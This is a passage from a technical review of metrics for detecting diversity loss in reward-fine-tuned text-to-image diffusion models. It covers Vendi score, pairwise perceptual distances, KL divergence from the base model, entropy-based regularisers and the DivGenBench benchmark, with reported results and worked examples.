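In the first set, two of the six pairs are identical and the other four have a distance of 1, so the mean distance is 4/6. The entropy is $\log 2$, so the Vendi score is 2. In the third set, the entropy is $\tfrac12 \log 2 + \tfrac12 \log 6 \approx 1.24$, so the Vendi score is $e^{1.24} \approx 3.46$. The first set has the same mean distance as the others, even though it contains only two different pictures.

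Mean distance also responds weakly when a model starts to repeat one picture. Suppose 12 images have nothing in common, so the mean distance is 1 and the Vendi score is 12. If six of them become identical, the mean distance falls only to 0.77, while the Vendi score falls to 4.9.

The loss of several kinds of image can be just as hard to detect from mean pairwise distance. If a model produces $k$ equally common and completely different kinds of image, the expected distance between two images is $1 - 1/k$ and the Vendi score of a large sample approaches $k$. When $k$ drops from 20 to 10, the expected distance falls from 0.95 to 0.90, but the Vendi score halves. Mean distance becomes much more sensitive when few kinds remain, so it may be more useful for confirming a severe collapse than for detecting the start of one.

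Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on simulated vectors and on text. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them and how different the categories were. Several measures did better on all three tests than mean pairwise distance, the most widely used, and Graph Entropy did best overall. The tests used 10,000 items at a time, so the ranking may not hold for a dozen images of the same subject.

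### Reading a Vendi score

The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of images, so it is comparable only between samples of the same size. Barceló and colleagues computed it on samples of 500 to 11,000 generated faces and chose a sample size of 2,142 because most of the increase in the score had occurred by that size.

When images from different prompts are pooled, the Vendi score reflects differences between prompts as well as diversity within each one. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports a score of 79.0 for a base model with 40 images per prompt. Because the score cannot exceed the number of images, the calculation must have combined images from different prompts. Friedman and Dieng show that when several equally large groups have nothing in common, the combined score is the number of groups multiplied by the geometric mean of their separate scores. With 10 such prompts and a score of 3 within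 each, the pooled score is 30. If the images within each prompt became identical, it would still be 10. Computing the score separately for each prompt and then averaging excludes the differences between prompts.

Stein and colleagues similarly computed the Vendi score within each class for models that generate images by class. They preferred this per-class score to recall and coverage because it was uncorrelated with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. With a good encoder, recall and coverage correlated quite strongly with these human judgments, which suggests that they partly measure realism.

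The effective number also depends on the similarity function. Suppose 12 images from one prompt are all a cosine distance of 0.242 apart, a typical DreamSim value for a base model. Their Vendi score is about 2.9, even though all 12 may be plainly different pictures. At a distance of 0.119, the score is about 1.8. Both scores are low because encoders assign fairly high similarity to any two images from the same prompt.

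The choice of features can determine whether the Vendi score rises or falls. When Barceló and colleagues used HRF-D with a reward for large files, the score rose from 2.80 to 3.20 on raw pixels but fell slightly, from 10.34 to 10.30, on CLIP features. With DDPO and a reward for small files, the pixel score more than doubled, while the CLIP score rose by 26%.

### Agreement with human judgments of variety

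People find diversity hard to judge unless they know which kind to look for. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, showed raters two sets of images and asked which was more diverse. The sets came from a test collection for which the researchers had already decided which attribute should count, such as the material of a chair.

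| Instructions to raters | Correct, sets of 4 | Correct, sets of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute not named | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Attribute named | 82.5% | 53.3% |

Raters could answer "left", "right" or "equally diverse", or say they were unable to answer, so the figures in the first row are no better than guessing. Asking raters to count the different values of the attribute before answering raised the score for sets of eight to 77.9%. The low scores without a named attribute don't mean that people cannot see variety, because some test sets varied in subject but not in the intended attribute. A rater who called such a set diverse had interpreted the question reasonably but was marked wrong.

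Albuquerque and colleagues then used these instructions to compare five image generators and checked the Vendi score against the raters' choices. With the best features they found, the score matched those choices about 65% of the time, and 80% of the time for pairs of models that differed more. The score may therefore be fairly reliable for comparing a base model with a badly collapsed one, but less so for two neighbouring checkpoints early in training. This is an extrapolation, because the study didn't test checkpoints from a reward fine-tuning run.

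### Diversity after DiffusionNFT

In *ReNFT*, Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026) report some of the most detailed pairwise measurements after reward fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and, separately, on GenEval. They then generated 12 images per model for each of 100 held-out prompts, using the same initial noise for every model. With LPIPS, DreamSim and DINOv3, they measured the distances between all 66 pairs of images for each prompt, then averaged them within each prompt and across prompts.

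Besides DiffusionNFT, the comparison includes DiverseGRPO, which adds a bonus for variety to the reward; E²PO, which perturbs the prompt's representation during training; and ReNFT, Bao and colleagues' method for repairing a model that has already collapsed. The first table shows the PickScore runs, and its E²PO results come from the team's own reproduction.

| Model | Guidance scale | PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | LPIPS diversity | DreamSim diversity | DINOv3 diversity |
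|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.5 | 21.73 | 6.03 | 1.06 | 0.295 | 0.599 | 0.242 | 0.251 |
| Flow-GRPO | 4.5 | 22.90 | 6.28 | 1.31 | 0.305 | 0.463 | 0.122 | 0.134 |
| DiverseGRPO | 4.5 | 22.99 | 6.23 | 1.27 | 0.332 | 0.506 | 0.163 | 0.145 |
| E²PO | 1 | 23.17 | 6.31 | 1.34 | 0.327 | 0.498 | 0.166 | 0.159 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1 | 23.51 | 6.59 | 1.44 | 0.327 | 0.430 | 0.119 | 0.112 |
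| ReNFT | 1 | 23.26 | 6.34 | 1.41 | 0.323 | 0.565 | 0.189 | 0.182 |

DiffusionNFT raised PickScore from 21.73 to 23.51, and all three held-out scores also rose. But DreamSim diversity fell by about half, from 0.242 to 0.119.

The GenEval runs show the same pattern.

| Model | Guidance scale | GenEval | LPIPS diversity | DreamSim diversity | DINOv3 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.5 | 0.654 | 0.687 | 0.339 | 0.379 |
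| Flow-GRPO | 4.5 | 0.802 | 0.343 | 0.176 | 0.205 |
| DiverseGRPO | 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.454 | 0.198 | 0.246 |
| E²PO | 1 | 0.921 | 0.463 | 0.204 | 0.258 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1 | 0.946 | 0.292 | 0.149 | 0.186 |
| ReNFT | 1 | 0.937 | 0.496 | 0.231 | 0.295 |

The base model is the same in both tables, but its DreamSim diversity is 40% higher on the GenEval prompts, so diversity figures are comparable only when the prompts are the same.

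All three distances show that DiffusionNFT reduced diversity, but they differ on how much. After training on GenEval, all three fell by between 51% and 57%. After training on PickScore, DreamSim fell by 51% and DINOv3 by 55%, but LPIPS fell by only 28%. This difference may come from the style of the images. Training on GenEval led to plain white backgrounds for prompts that involve counting, and the LPIPS distance between white areas is close to zero. Training on PickScore led to ornate, densely textured pictures. Two such pictures can have the same subject and composition but differ in fine detail almost everywhere, which keeps LPIPS high. LPIPS alone would have made the PickScore collapse look much milder than the GenEval one.

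The collapse is not specific to Stable Diffusion 3.5. When Bao and colleagues repeated the PickScore experiment on two sizes of FLUX.2-klein-base, DiffusionNFT reduced DreamSim diversity from 0.246 to 0.127 on the smaller model and from 0.232 to 0.130 on the larger one.

### The guidance confound

The base model used a guidance scale of 4.5 and the DiffusionNFT model used 1, so some of the difference in their diversity could come from sampling rather than training. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are between complete methods, each with its own sampling settings, and are not controlled tests of guidance.

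The difference in guidance probably makes the collapse look smaller than it is, because guidance usually lowers diversity. In tests by Stein and colleagues, the image generator DiT-XL-2 had a higher per-class Vendi score without guidance than with it, whichever encoder they used. Sampling both models at a guidance scale of 1 would probably raise the base model's 0.242 and leave DiffusionNFT's 0.119 unchanged. Sampling both at 4.5 would probably lower DiffusionNFT's score. Either change would increase the measured loss of diversity.

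However, comparing both models at a guidance scale of 1 would have a drawback, because base models often produce blurry or incomplete images without guidance, and these can add to the measured diversity. DiffusionNFT also teaches the model to produce good images without guidance, so part of the loss of diversity may come from the model learning to reproduce guidance's usual effect. Comparing each model at its normal setting is reasonable for a user who wants to know what will change in practice.

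Flow-GRPO also used a guidance scale of 4.5. Its DreamSim diversity was 0.122 after training on PickScore and 0.176 after training on GenEval, about half the base model's value in both cases. Reward fine-tuning therefore greatly reduced diversity even when the guidance scale stayed the same.

The mismatch also makes some comparisons between fine-tuned models misleading. On PickScore, Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT have almost the same DreamSim diversity, but DiffusionNFT had the advantage of a lower guidance scale, so its underlying collapse is probably worse. ReNFT has the same advantage over DiverseGRPO, so its lead of 0.189 to 0.163 overstates the difference between the training methods. ReNFT's lead over E²PO, which scored 0.166, is better evidence because both used a guidance scale of 1.

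### Repairing a collapsed model

ReNFT starts from a DiffusionNFT model that has already lost most of its variety and trains it for another 50 steps. At each training step, it generates two images from the same prompt and initial noise. For the first image, the base model performs one of every three denoising steps and the fine-tuned model performs the other two. For the second, the fine-tuned model performs every denoising step, but one of every three uses a blank prompt. The blank prompt brings out the look that fine-tuning has made the default.

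The original reward model then scores both images, and the DiffusionNFT loss moves the model towards the better one and away from the other. For PickScore, a further rule ensures that at least half of the images the model moves towards come from the first route. The loss does not include a diversity measure. After the repair, the model generates images without the base model's help.

Bao and colleagues report that ReNFT retained 98.9% of DiffusionNFT's PickScore and 99.0% of its GenEval score, while DreamSim diversity rose by 58.8% and 55.0%. The PickScore percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because even the untrained base model reaches 92% of DiffusionNFT's PickScore. Measuring from the base model instead of from zero gives the following results.

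| Training reward | Share of the reward gain kept | Share of the lost DreamSim diversity regained |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 86% | 57% |
| GenEval | 97% | 43% |

This is still a good tradeoff, especially on GenEval, though the repaired model remains clearly less varied than the base model. The result also held on FLUX.2-klein-base, where the repair raised DreamSim diversity by 33% and 35% on the two model sizes. ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose slightly on both.

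Bao and colleagues conclude that collapse is "suppression, not deletion". DiffusionNFT trains only on images the model generates, so it should mainly change how often the model produces kinds of image it could already produce. Fifty steps seem too few for the model to learn lost kinds of image from scratch. The team also generated images from a blank prompt with the same noise before fine-tuning, after the collapse and during the repair. As the repair progressed, individual images became more like those the base model had made from the same noise.

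This is good evidence that the lost variety is easy to restore, but it doesn't show that the collapsed model still contained it. The fine-tuning changed only added LoRA weights, so the base model was unchanged, and one of the two repair routes used it for a third of the steps. The collapsed model could have relearned the missing images from those steps. As with the sleeping dogs earlier, ordinary training has almost no signal to bring such images back, but mixing in base-model steps returns them to the training data. A repair that never used the base model would be a stronger test of whether the collapsed model still contained the lost variety.

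Pairwise diversity also cannot show whether the repaired model has recovered the kinds of image that disappeared. Its images differ more from each other, but they could be new kinds. Measuring the repaired model's recall or coverage against the base model would help to distinguish these cases.

The repair is also temporary if training continues. On PickScore, diversity peaked after about 35 steps and then declined. The reward model initially scored the image made with the base model's help higher in 84% of pairs, but by around step 20 this had fallen below half, so training increasingly rewarded images with the fine-tuned model's default look. Choosing prompts at random, instead of those least like the model's blank-prompt images, made the gains even shorter-lived, and diversity ended below its starting level.

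### High diversity from bad images

One ReNFT experiment shows that diversity can rise even when a model gets worse. Bao and colleagues tried alternating the steps one for one, so that the base model or the blank prompt accounted for half of each route instead of a third. The blank-prompt route then consistently produced images with low rewards, so the base-model route won nearly every comparison. The model's images developed abnormal saturation and contrast, and its reward collapsed, but diversity rose because the outputs were degenerate. A developer who selected the checkpoint with the highest DreamSim diversity could have chosen a broken model.

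Less extreme settings showed the same trade-off. DiffusionNFT pushes the model away from bad images, using a slowly updated copy of the model as a reference. Updating this copy without delay gave the repair its highest diversity but its lowest reward. Generating the training images in 12 steps instead of 36 also increased diversity, but reward dropped rapidly, probably because some of the images were unfinished.

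Vendi scores have the same weakness, and Friedman and Dieng recommend using theirs with a measure of quality. That measure should be a held-out score, because the training reward may favour the artifacts that make the images differ.

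## Distance from the base model

The broken model in the ReNFT experiment scored well on diversity, but its images probably looked little like the base model's. Distance from the base model can therefore reveal failures that pairwise diversity misses. Researchers use the idea for at least three different quantities:

- the KL divergence between the two models at each denoising step, added up over all the steps
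- the distance between the two models' distributions of finished images
- the average distance between the two models' images from the same seed

FID and recall computed against base-model images estimate the distance between the output distributions of the fine-tuned and base models. Training with a KL penalty instead uses the sum of the KL divergences at each denoising step, because this sum is much easier to compute.

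### KL divergence at each denoising step

The probability of a finished image under a diffusion model is hard to compute because that requires summing over every noisy path that could lead to the image, but each step is simple. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes a step as a draw of $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ and variance $s_t^2 = \sigma_t^2\,dt$ in every direction. The noise schedule fixes the variance, so fine-tuning can change only the mean.

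For one step, the log of the probability ratio between the fine-tuned and base models is

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)} = \frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_{\text{base}}\|^2 - \|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2 s_t^2}.$$

If the fine-tuned model draws $x_{t-1}$, the second squared distance averages $d\,s_t^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The first averages $\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{base}}\|^2 + d\,s_t^2$. The noise terms cancel, which leaves

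$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{base}}\|^2}{2 s_t^2}.$$

So the KL for one step is the squared difference between two predictions, scaled by the step's noise. For flow-matching models, substituting Tan and colleagues' formula for the mean gives it in terms of the network's direct output, the velocity $v$:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{dt}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2 \|v_\theta - v_{\text{base}}\|^2.$$

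The factor in front depends on the sampler's noise level and grows without limit as the noise approaches zero. The same pair of networks can therefore have very different KLs under different samplers, so KL values are comparable only if the noise schedule is the same.

Both models start from the same distribution of noise, so adding up the average KL of each step gives the KL between their whole denoising paths. This total has two parts:

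$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}_t] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)\big)\Big].$$

The last term compares the two models' denoising paths to the same final image. It is never negative, so the sum is an upper bound on the KL between the models' distributions of final images. Suppose a model has two steps, each with a noise variance of 1, and fine-tuning adds 1 to the first mean and subtracts 1 from the second. The final images have the same distribution as before, but the sum is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$.

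A low sum can therefore rule out a collapse, but a high sum doesn't show that one has happened. If the base model draws each of the four dogs a quarter of the time, collapsing to the digging puppy requires a KL of at least $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so a sum below 1.39 rules out that collapse.

### Movement and narrowing

Even the exact KL between final images responds more to movement than to narrowing. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the KL from a base model with mean 0 and variance 1 is

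$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12 m^2 + \tfrac12\,(v - 1 - \ln v).$$

The saturation model that moved to a mean of 1 and kept its variance has a KL of 0.50. The model that also lost half its variance has a KL of about 0.60, so the narrowing adds only 0.10. With the weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the KL is 50 for the model that kept all its variance and 2.4 for the model that lost 91% of it.

KL has one advantage over FID. Its $-\ln v$ term grows without limit as the variance approaches zero, while FID's spread term levels off. But KL doesn't show whether the variance has fallen or risen. Doubling the variance adds 0.15 to KL, which is more than halving it adds.

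Movement dominates the KL even more for images because they have many features. If fine-tuning shifts 100 independent features by half a standard deviation each, perhaps towards warmer colours and sharper edges, the KL is 12.5. Losing three of the four dogs as well would add only 1.39.

### Images from the same seed

Comparing images that the base and fine-tuned models generate from the same seed shows the effect of fine-tuning. In Jena and colleagues' image grids, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG) kept the large-scale structure of the base model's images and changed mainly the style. Averaging a perceptual distance over such pairs would give a metric.

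In the saturation example, let the seed be a number $z$ drawn from the base distribution, and let the base model's image be $z$ itself. The table compares three fine-tuned models, including one that reverses which seed gives which image.

| Fine-tuned image | Variance | KL between outputs | Mean squared distance, same seed | Mean squared distance, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z + 1$ | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
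| $1 + 0.71z$ | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 2.50 |
| $-z$ | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The reversed model has the largest same-seed distance, although its output distribution hasn't changed. Same-seed distance, like the summed KL, can therefore overstate how much the output distribution has changed. For the other two models, same-seed distance equals the FID because pairing by seed happens to give the smallest possible average squared distance.

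The difference between the last two columns gives some information about collapse, since it would be zero if every seed gave the same fine-tuned image. It is 2.00 for the model that only shifted and 1.41 for the one that also narrowed. But it is negative for the reversed model, which has lost no variety, so a small difference would need checking against pairwise diversity.

*iADD* provides some evidence that larger displacement doesn't have to mean less diversity. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise CLIPScore, the similarity between an image and its prompt in CLIP features. One version updated randomly chosen denoising steps, and another updated only the late ones. Updating random steps displaced the finished images more throughout training and, in a related comparison, also gave higher diversity, measured with a CLIP-based version of the Inception Score.

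The same paper measured contraction more directly, by calculating how much the generator shrinks a small region of noise as it turns it into images. The result is a log-determinant, and lower values mean more shrinkage. In the saturation example, the log-determinant is 0 for $z + 1$ and −0.35 for $1 + 0.71z$, so shifting the images doesn't change it. With equal compute, it was −27,568 after updating every step and −25,963 after updating only some of them. The difference of 1,605 is 3.7 times its standard error. The paper gives no value for the base model, so we can't tell how much either version contracted during fine-tuning. The measure also includes contraction in fine texture, which may have little to do with the variety people notice.

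### Why policy entropy stays constant

In reinforcement learning for language models, researchers often measure diversity with entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many options. Adding entropy to the training objective discourages collapse. Tan and colleagues show that applying this idea directly to flow-matching models fails. Because the entropy of the finished images is too hard to compute, they consider the entropy of each denoising step, which they call policy entropy.

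The proof uses the fixed variance again. The log density of a step is

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2 s_t^2} - \frac d2 \ln(2\pi s_t^2).$$

The sampler sets $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + s_t\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. The first term is therefore $-\|\epsilon\|^2/2$, whatever mean the network predicts. Since $\|\epsilon\|^2$ averages $d$, the entropy is

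$$H_t = \frac d2 + \frac d2 \ln(2\pi s_t^2).$$

The network's weights don't appear in this formula, so fine-tuning can't change the entropy of each step. Adding up the steps doesn't help, because the entropy of the whole path is also constant. It equals the entropy of the finished image plus the entropy of the path given that image, so if the finished images become less varied, the paths leading to each one become more varied by the same amount.

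Tan and colleagues' training curves match the theory. Policy entropy stayed nearly flat, as did variance in the latent space, the compressed representation in which the model denoises. But the variance of the images fell in pixels, in the reward model's features, and in the features of the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.

Their replacement, perceptual entropy, decodes $x_{t-1}$ and the predicted mean into images and compares them with a feature encoder $\phi$:

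$$H_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\phi(x_{t-1}) - \phi(\mu)\|^2}{2 s_t^2}\right] + \text{constant}.$$

Perceptual entropy roughly measures how much the noise added in one step changes the encoder's features. Tan and colleagues found that reward rose approximately linearly as $\exp(H_{\text{perc}})$ fell, similar to a relationship between reward and entropy in language models. But because perceptual entropy covers the noise of one step at a time, starting from a given $x_t$, it leaves out differences between images that come from their initial noise. It is therefore only an indirect measure of how varied the finished images are.

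To test perceptual entropy as a training signal, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.dev, a flow-matching model, with PickScore as the reward. Their method, Perc-EC, adds perceptual entropy to each image's reward. They measured diversity on 100 images for each of 85 prompts.

| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | DINO diversity | Vendi score (DINO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.226 | 1.089 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
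| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.289 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
| Policy entropy bonus | 0.240 | 1.362 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| Perceptual entropy bonus, PickScore features | 0.239 | 1.365 | 0.69 | 4.52 |
| Perc-EC, PickScore features, weight 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.446 | 0.66 | 4.10 |
| Perc-EC, PickScore features, weight 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.340 | 0.78 | 6.41 |

The policy entropy bonus had almost no effect on diversity, as the theory predicts. The same bonus computed on PickScore features kept about three quarters of Flow-GRPO's gain in PickScore and restored nearly all of the lost DINO diversity. Since training didn't use DINO, the diversity gain isn't specific to the encoder used for the bonus. In a small user study, raters judged Perc-EC's image sets more diverse than Flow-GRPO's in 82% of comparisons and rated the two similarly for quality.

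The KL penalty did worse, restoring 44% of the lost DINO diversity but keeping only about 40% of the gain in PickScore. It looks better on ImageReward, where it kept 70% of the gain. These results are for one penalty weight, so they don't show the best tradeoff a KL penalty could achieve.

One of Tan and colleagues' ablations is harder to reconcile with the theory. When they replaced perceptual entropy with policy entropy inside Perc-EC, DINO diversity was 0.61, compared with 0.66 for the full method and 0.54 for Flow-GRPO. More than half of the improvement therefore remained, even though policy entropy should contain no information about diversity. For an individual image, policy entropy amounts to random noise in the reward, and this noise may itself have slowed the collapse. A run with random rewards of the same size would test this.

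### Sweeping the strength of regularisation

One penalty weight gives only one point on the reward–diversity frontier. Jena and colleagues traced more of it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and HPSv2 and varying three ways of keeping a model close to its base:

- **KL penalty.** They used eight weights from 0.1 to 50. Each weight requires its own training run, which took 32 GPU-hours.
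- **LoRA scaling.** This multiplies the added LoRA weights by a number between 0 and 1 after training. If the training loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, the result is the same as training with a penalty on distance from the base model's weights.
- **Annealed guidance (AIG).** At each sampling step, this averages the two models' predictions. With $T$ steps, the base model's share is $1 - ((T-t)/T)^p$, which falls from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end. They tried seven values of $p$ from 1 to 5. Halfway through sampling, the base model's share is 50% for $p = 1$ and 97% for $p = 5$.

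For models trained on PickScore, AIG gave the best tradeoff between reward and every measure of similarity to the base model, including the spectral covariance distance. Its lead was smaller for models trained on HPSv2. Of the other two methods, LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty after training on PickScore, but the KL penalty did better after training on HPSv2.

Jena and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is a poor fit for diffusion models because it treats every step alike. They want regularisation to be strong early in sampling and weak later. By the same reasoning, it may be useful to report KL separately for early and late steps. A rise only in the late steps would be more consistent with a change in style than with the loss of whole kinds of image.

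However, the comparison may understate how well a KL penalty can work. Jena and colleagues computed the penalty's gradient only through the last sampling step, as they did for the reward. The penalty therefore did not directly influence the early steps that matter most for diversity. A version that used gradients from every step might have performed better.

The best KL weight also differed greatly between models. With PickScore, SDXL produced high-quality images at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and worked best at 0.1. Jena and colleagues explain that the same weight means different things for different networks. Their penalty uses the squared difference between the fine-tuned and base models' noise predictions but omits the scale factors in the KL formula. Those factors depend on the noise schedule, and SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4 used different samplers.

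The breakdown is surprising, since a very strong penalty should keep a model close to its base. Training instability may have caused it, because every run used the same learning rate regardless of the penalty. Whatever the cause, a developer can't copy a KL weight from one model to another and expect the same drift. An alarm threshold for KL would probably need recalibrating too.

### Other divergences

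KL is one member of a large family called $f$-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{base}}}\left[f\!\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right)\right].$$

The function $f$ determines how strongly the measure responds when an image's probability rises or falls. In *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, Sun, Xia and colleagues compared several f-divergences by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on preferences between pairs of images. These included the usual KL, the KL with the two models swapped, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. The table shows part of their results on 400 prompts. Lower CLIP similarity and higher pixel difference both indicate more diversity.

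| Constraint | PickScore | Aesthetic | CLIP similarity between images | Pixel difference (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.91 | 5.65 | 0.799 | 0.0202 |
| Usual KL | 21.62 | 5.81 | 0.846 | 0.0234 |
| KL with the models swapped | 21.55 | 5.84 | 0.844 | 0.0240 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 21.64 | 5.88 | 0.847 | 0.0242 |

CLIP similarity rose under every divergence Sun and colleagues tested, but the images differed more in their pixels. They interpret this as less variety in the main subject and more in detail and structure.

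They recommend Jensen–Shannon because it scored highest on all four preference metrics. Most of its leads are tiny, though. On PickScore, it beats the usual KL by 0.014, while the standard error of each average is about 0.06. It also had the highest CLIP similarity of any version, so it was the least diverse on that measure.

A difference in penalty strength could explain both results. When the fine-tuned model is still close to the base model, every $f$-divergence is approximately

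$$D_f \approx \frac{f''(1)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{base}}}\left[\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

$f''(1)$ is 1 for both forward and reverse KL and 1/2 for Jensen–Shannon. At the same coefficient, the Jensen–Shannon penalty is therefore half as strong for small changes from the base model, which would allow more reward and less diversity. Comparing the divergences at equal levels of reward would separate the effect of their shape from the effect of their strength.

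### A warning or the price of improvement

Distance from the base model may signal overoptimization because reward models become unreliable on images unlike those they were trained on. He et al. accept this but argue that a fixed base model is a poor anchor, because penalizing distance from it also hinders real improvement. In their GenEval runs, within-prompt diversity was 21.73 with a KL penalty, almost as high as the base model's, and 15.91 without it. But the penalty also reduced the reward considerably, at least over 2,000 training steps, after which the GenEval score was 0.81 with the penalty and 0.94 without it.

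*iADD* also reports that its method achieves a better balance without a KL penalty. The evidence is limited, because the table for this experiment includes only the version with the penalty, which had a CLIPScore of 0.380 and an Inception Score of 1.300. Elsewhere, the paper gives scores of 0.383 and 1.304 for the version without the penalty, on a set of prompts about animals. If both versions were tested on the same prompts, the penalty made little difference.

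The saturation example shows why both views can be right. Suppose training rewards higher saturation without limit, so that the model's mean saturation rises to $m$ while its variance stays at 1. The model's KL divergence from the base model is then $m^2/2$. Suppose people's true reward is $-(x - a)^2/2$, where $a$ is their ideal saturation.

| People's ideal saturation | KL at which the true reward peaks | KL at which it is back to the base model's level |
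|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |

At a KL of 2, the model is the best this training run can produce for the second group, but no better than the base model for the first. KL alone therefore can't show whether that distance is needed for improvement, as it is for the second group, or is a sign of overoptimization, as it is for the first.

One could find where the peak lies for a real model by plotting human-judged quality against KL, as researchers have done for language models. Jena and colleagues plot KL against the reward model's score for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, which shows how much reward the models gain as they move away from the base, but not where people start to think the images are getting worse. Their user study compares AIG with DRaFT, and the 40 raters in *iADD*'s human evaluation saw one checkpoint per method, so neither study shows how quality changes with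 distance. That would require ratings of several checkpoints from the same run, with KL measured under the same noise schedule for each.

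## Narrowing of style, faces and layout across prompts

Distance from the base model shows that a model's images have changed, but not whether they have become alike in one respect, such as lighting or faces. Within-prompt diversity can miss this too. If fine-tuning makes every image glossy and brightly lit but leaves the poses as varied as before, two images of a dog still differ in pose, so the diversity score hardly falls.

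The invented figures below divide the variance of a base model's features by source.

| Source of variance | Within prompts | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 4.0 | 0 |
| Tone | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Subject | 0 | 14.0 |

If fine-tuning gives every image the same tone, the within-prompt variance falls only from 4.2 to 4.0, or about 5%, because images from one prompt usually have a similar tone anyway. The variance across all prompts also includes differences in tone between prompts, but it falls only from 20 to 18 because differences in subject are much larger. Only a separate measure of tone would show that all the variety in tone is gone.

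An attribute-specific test measures one attribute at a time, on prompts where that attribute should vary. Albuquerque and colleagues similarly had to tell their raters which attribute to consider.

### Different rewards, different templates

The attributes worth testing depend on the reward. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a model that added people to scenes that didn't call for them and drifted toward anime or illustration when the prompt didn't specify a style. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, a drift toward photorealism even when the prompt requested a cartoon. It notes that excessive photorealism is hard to judge from one image, so it compares each output with the frozen base model's image for the same prompt.

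Rule-based rewards affect images differently. One such reward uses a text-reading program to check whether an image contains the requested words. *GDRO* (2026) shows that training with Flow-GRPO on this reward makes the lettering larger, bolder and straighter, while other parts of the scene shrink or disappear.

*DiT-Reward* (2026) reports that two reward models trained on the same preference data produced different biases, although both eventually made faces and objects frontal and rigid. A test for one known template may therefore miss the template that another reward model produces.

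### How DivGenBench works

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DivGenBench, a benchmark of 3,200 prompts. It has four groups of 800, each built from templates and a list of keywords:

- **Identity.** Portrait prompts combine three ages, six ethnicities, two genders and 40 features, such as arched eyebrows.
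- **Style.** Prompts combine a subject with one of 27 art styles, such as Rococo.
- **Layout.** Prompts request two to five objects of one kind, from 80 kinds in COCO.
- **Tone.** Prompts add one of 18 keywords for saturation, contrast or brightness.

Each group has its own score. The Identity Divergence Score (IDS) uses ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to turn each face into a vector $v_i$ of 512 numbers. It is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the $N$ faces, so, despite its name, a lower score means more varied faces:

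$$\mathrm{IDS} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}.$$

Like other pairwise averages, IDS is poor at detecting repetition. The portrait prompts cover 36 combinations of age, ethnicity and gender. If a model drew only one face for each combination, about 3% of pairs would be identical, which would raise IDS by less than 0.03.

Artistic Style Coverage (ASC) compares generated pictures with real paintings from the WikiArt collection. For each generated picture, it finds the nearest painting according to CSD, an encoder of artistic style, and then counts how many different paintings turn up. Because this count depends on the number of pictures, the next step estimates how many paintings, $s^*$, an unlimited number of pictures would retrieve. If $s$ paintings are equally likely to turn up, $N$ pictures retrieve on average

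$$s\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{s}\right)^N\right)$$

different ones. If 1,000 pictures retrieve 632 different paintings, for example, the estimate is about 1,000. ASC divides the estimate for the generated pictures by the estimate for a separate set of real paintings. A score of 0.179 means that the model covers about 18% as much of the collection as real paintings do. Every picture has a nearest painting, however poor the match, so a botched picture can also add to the coverage.

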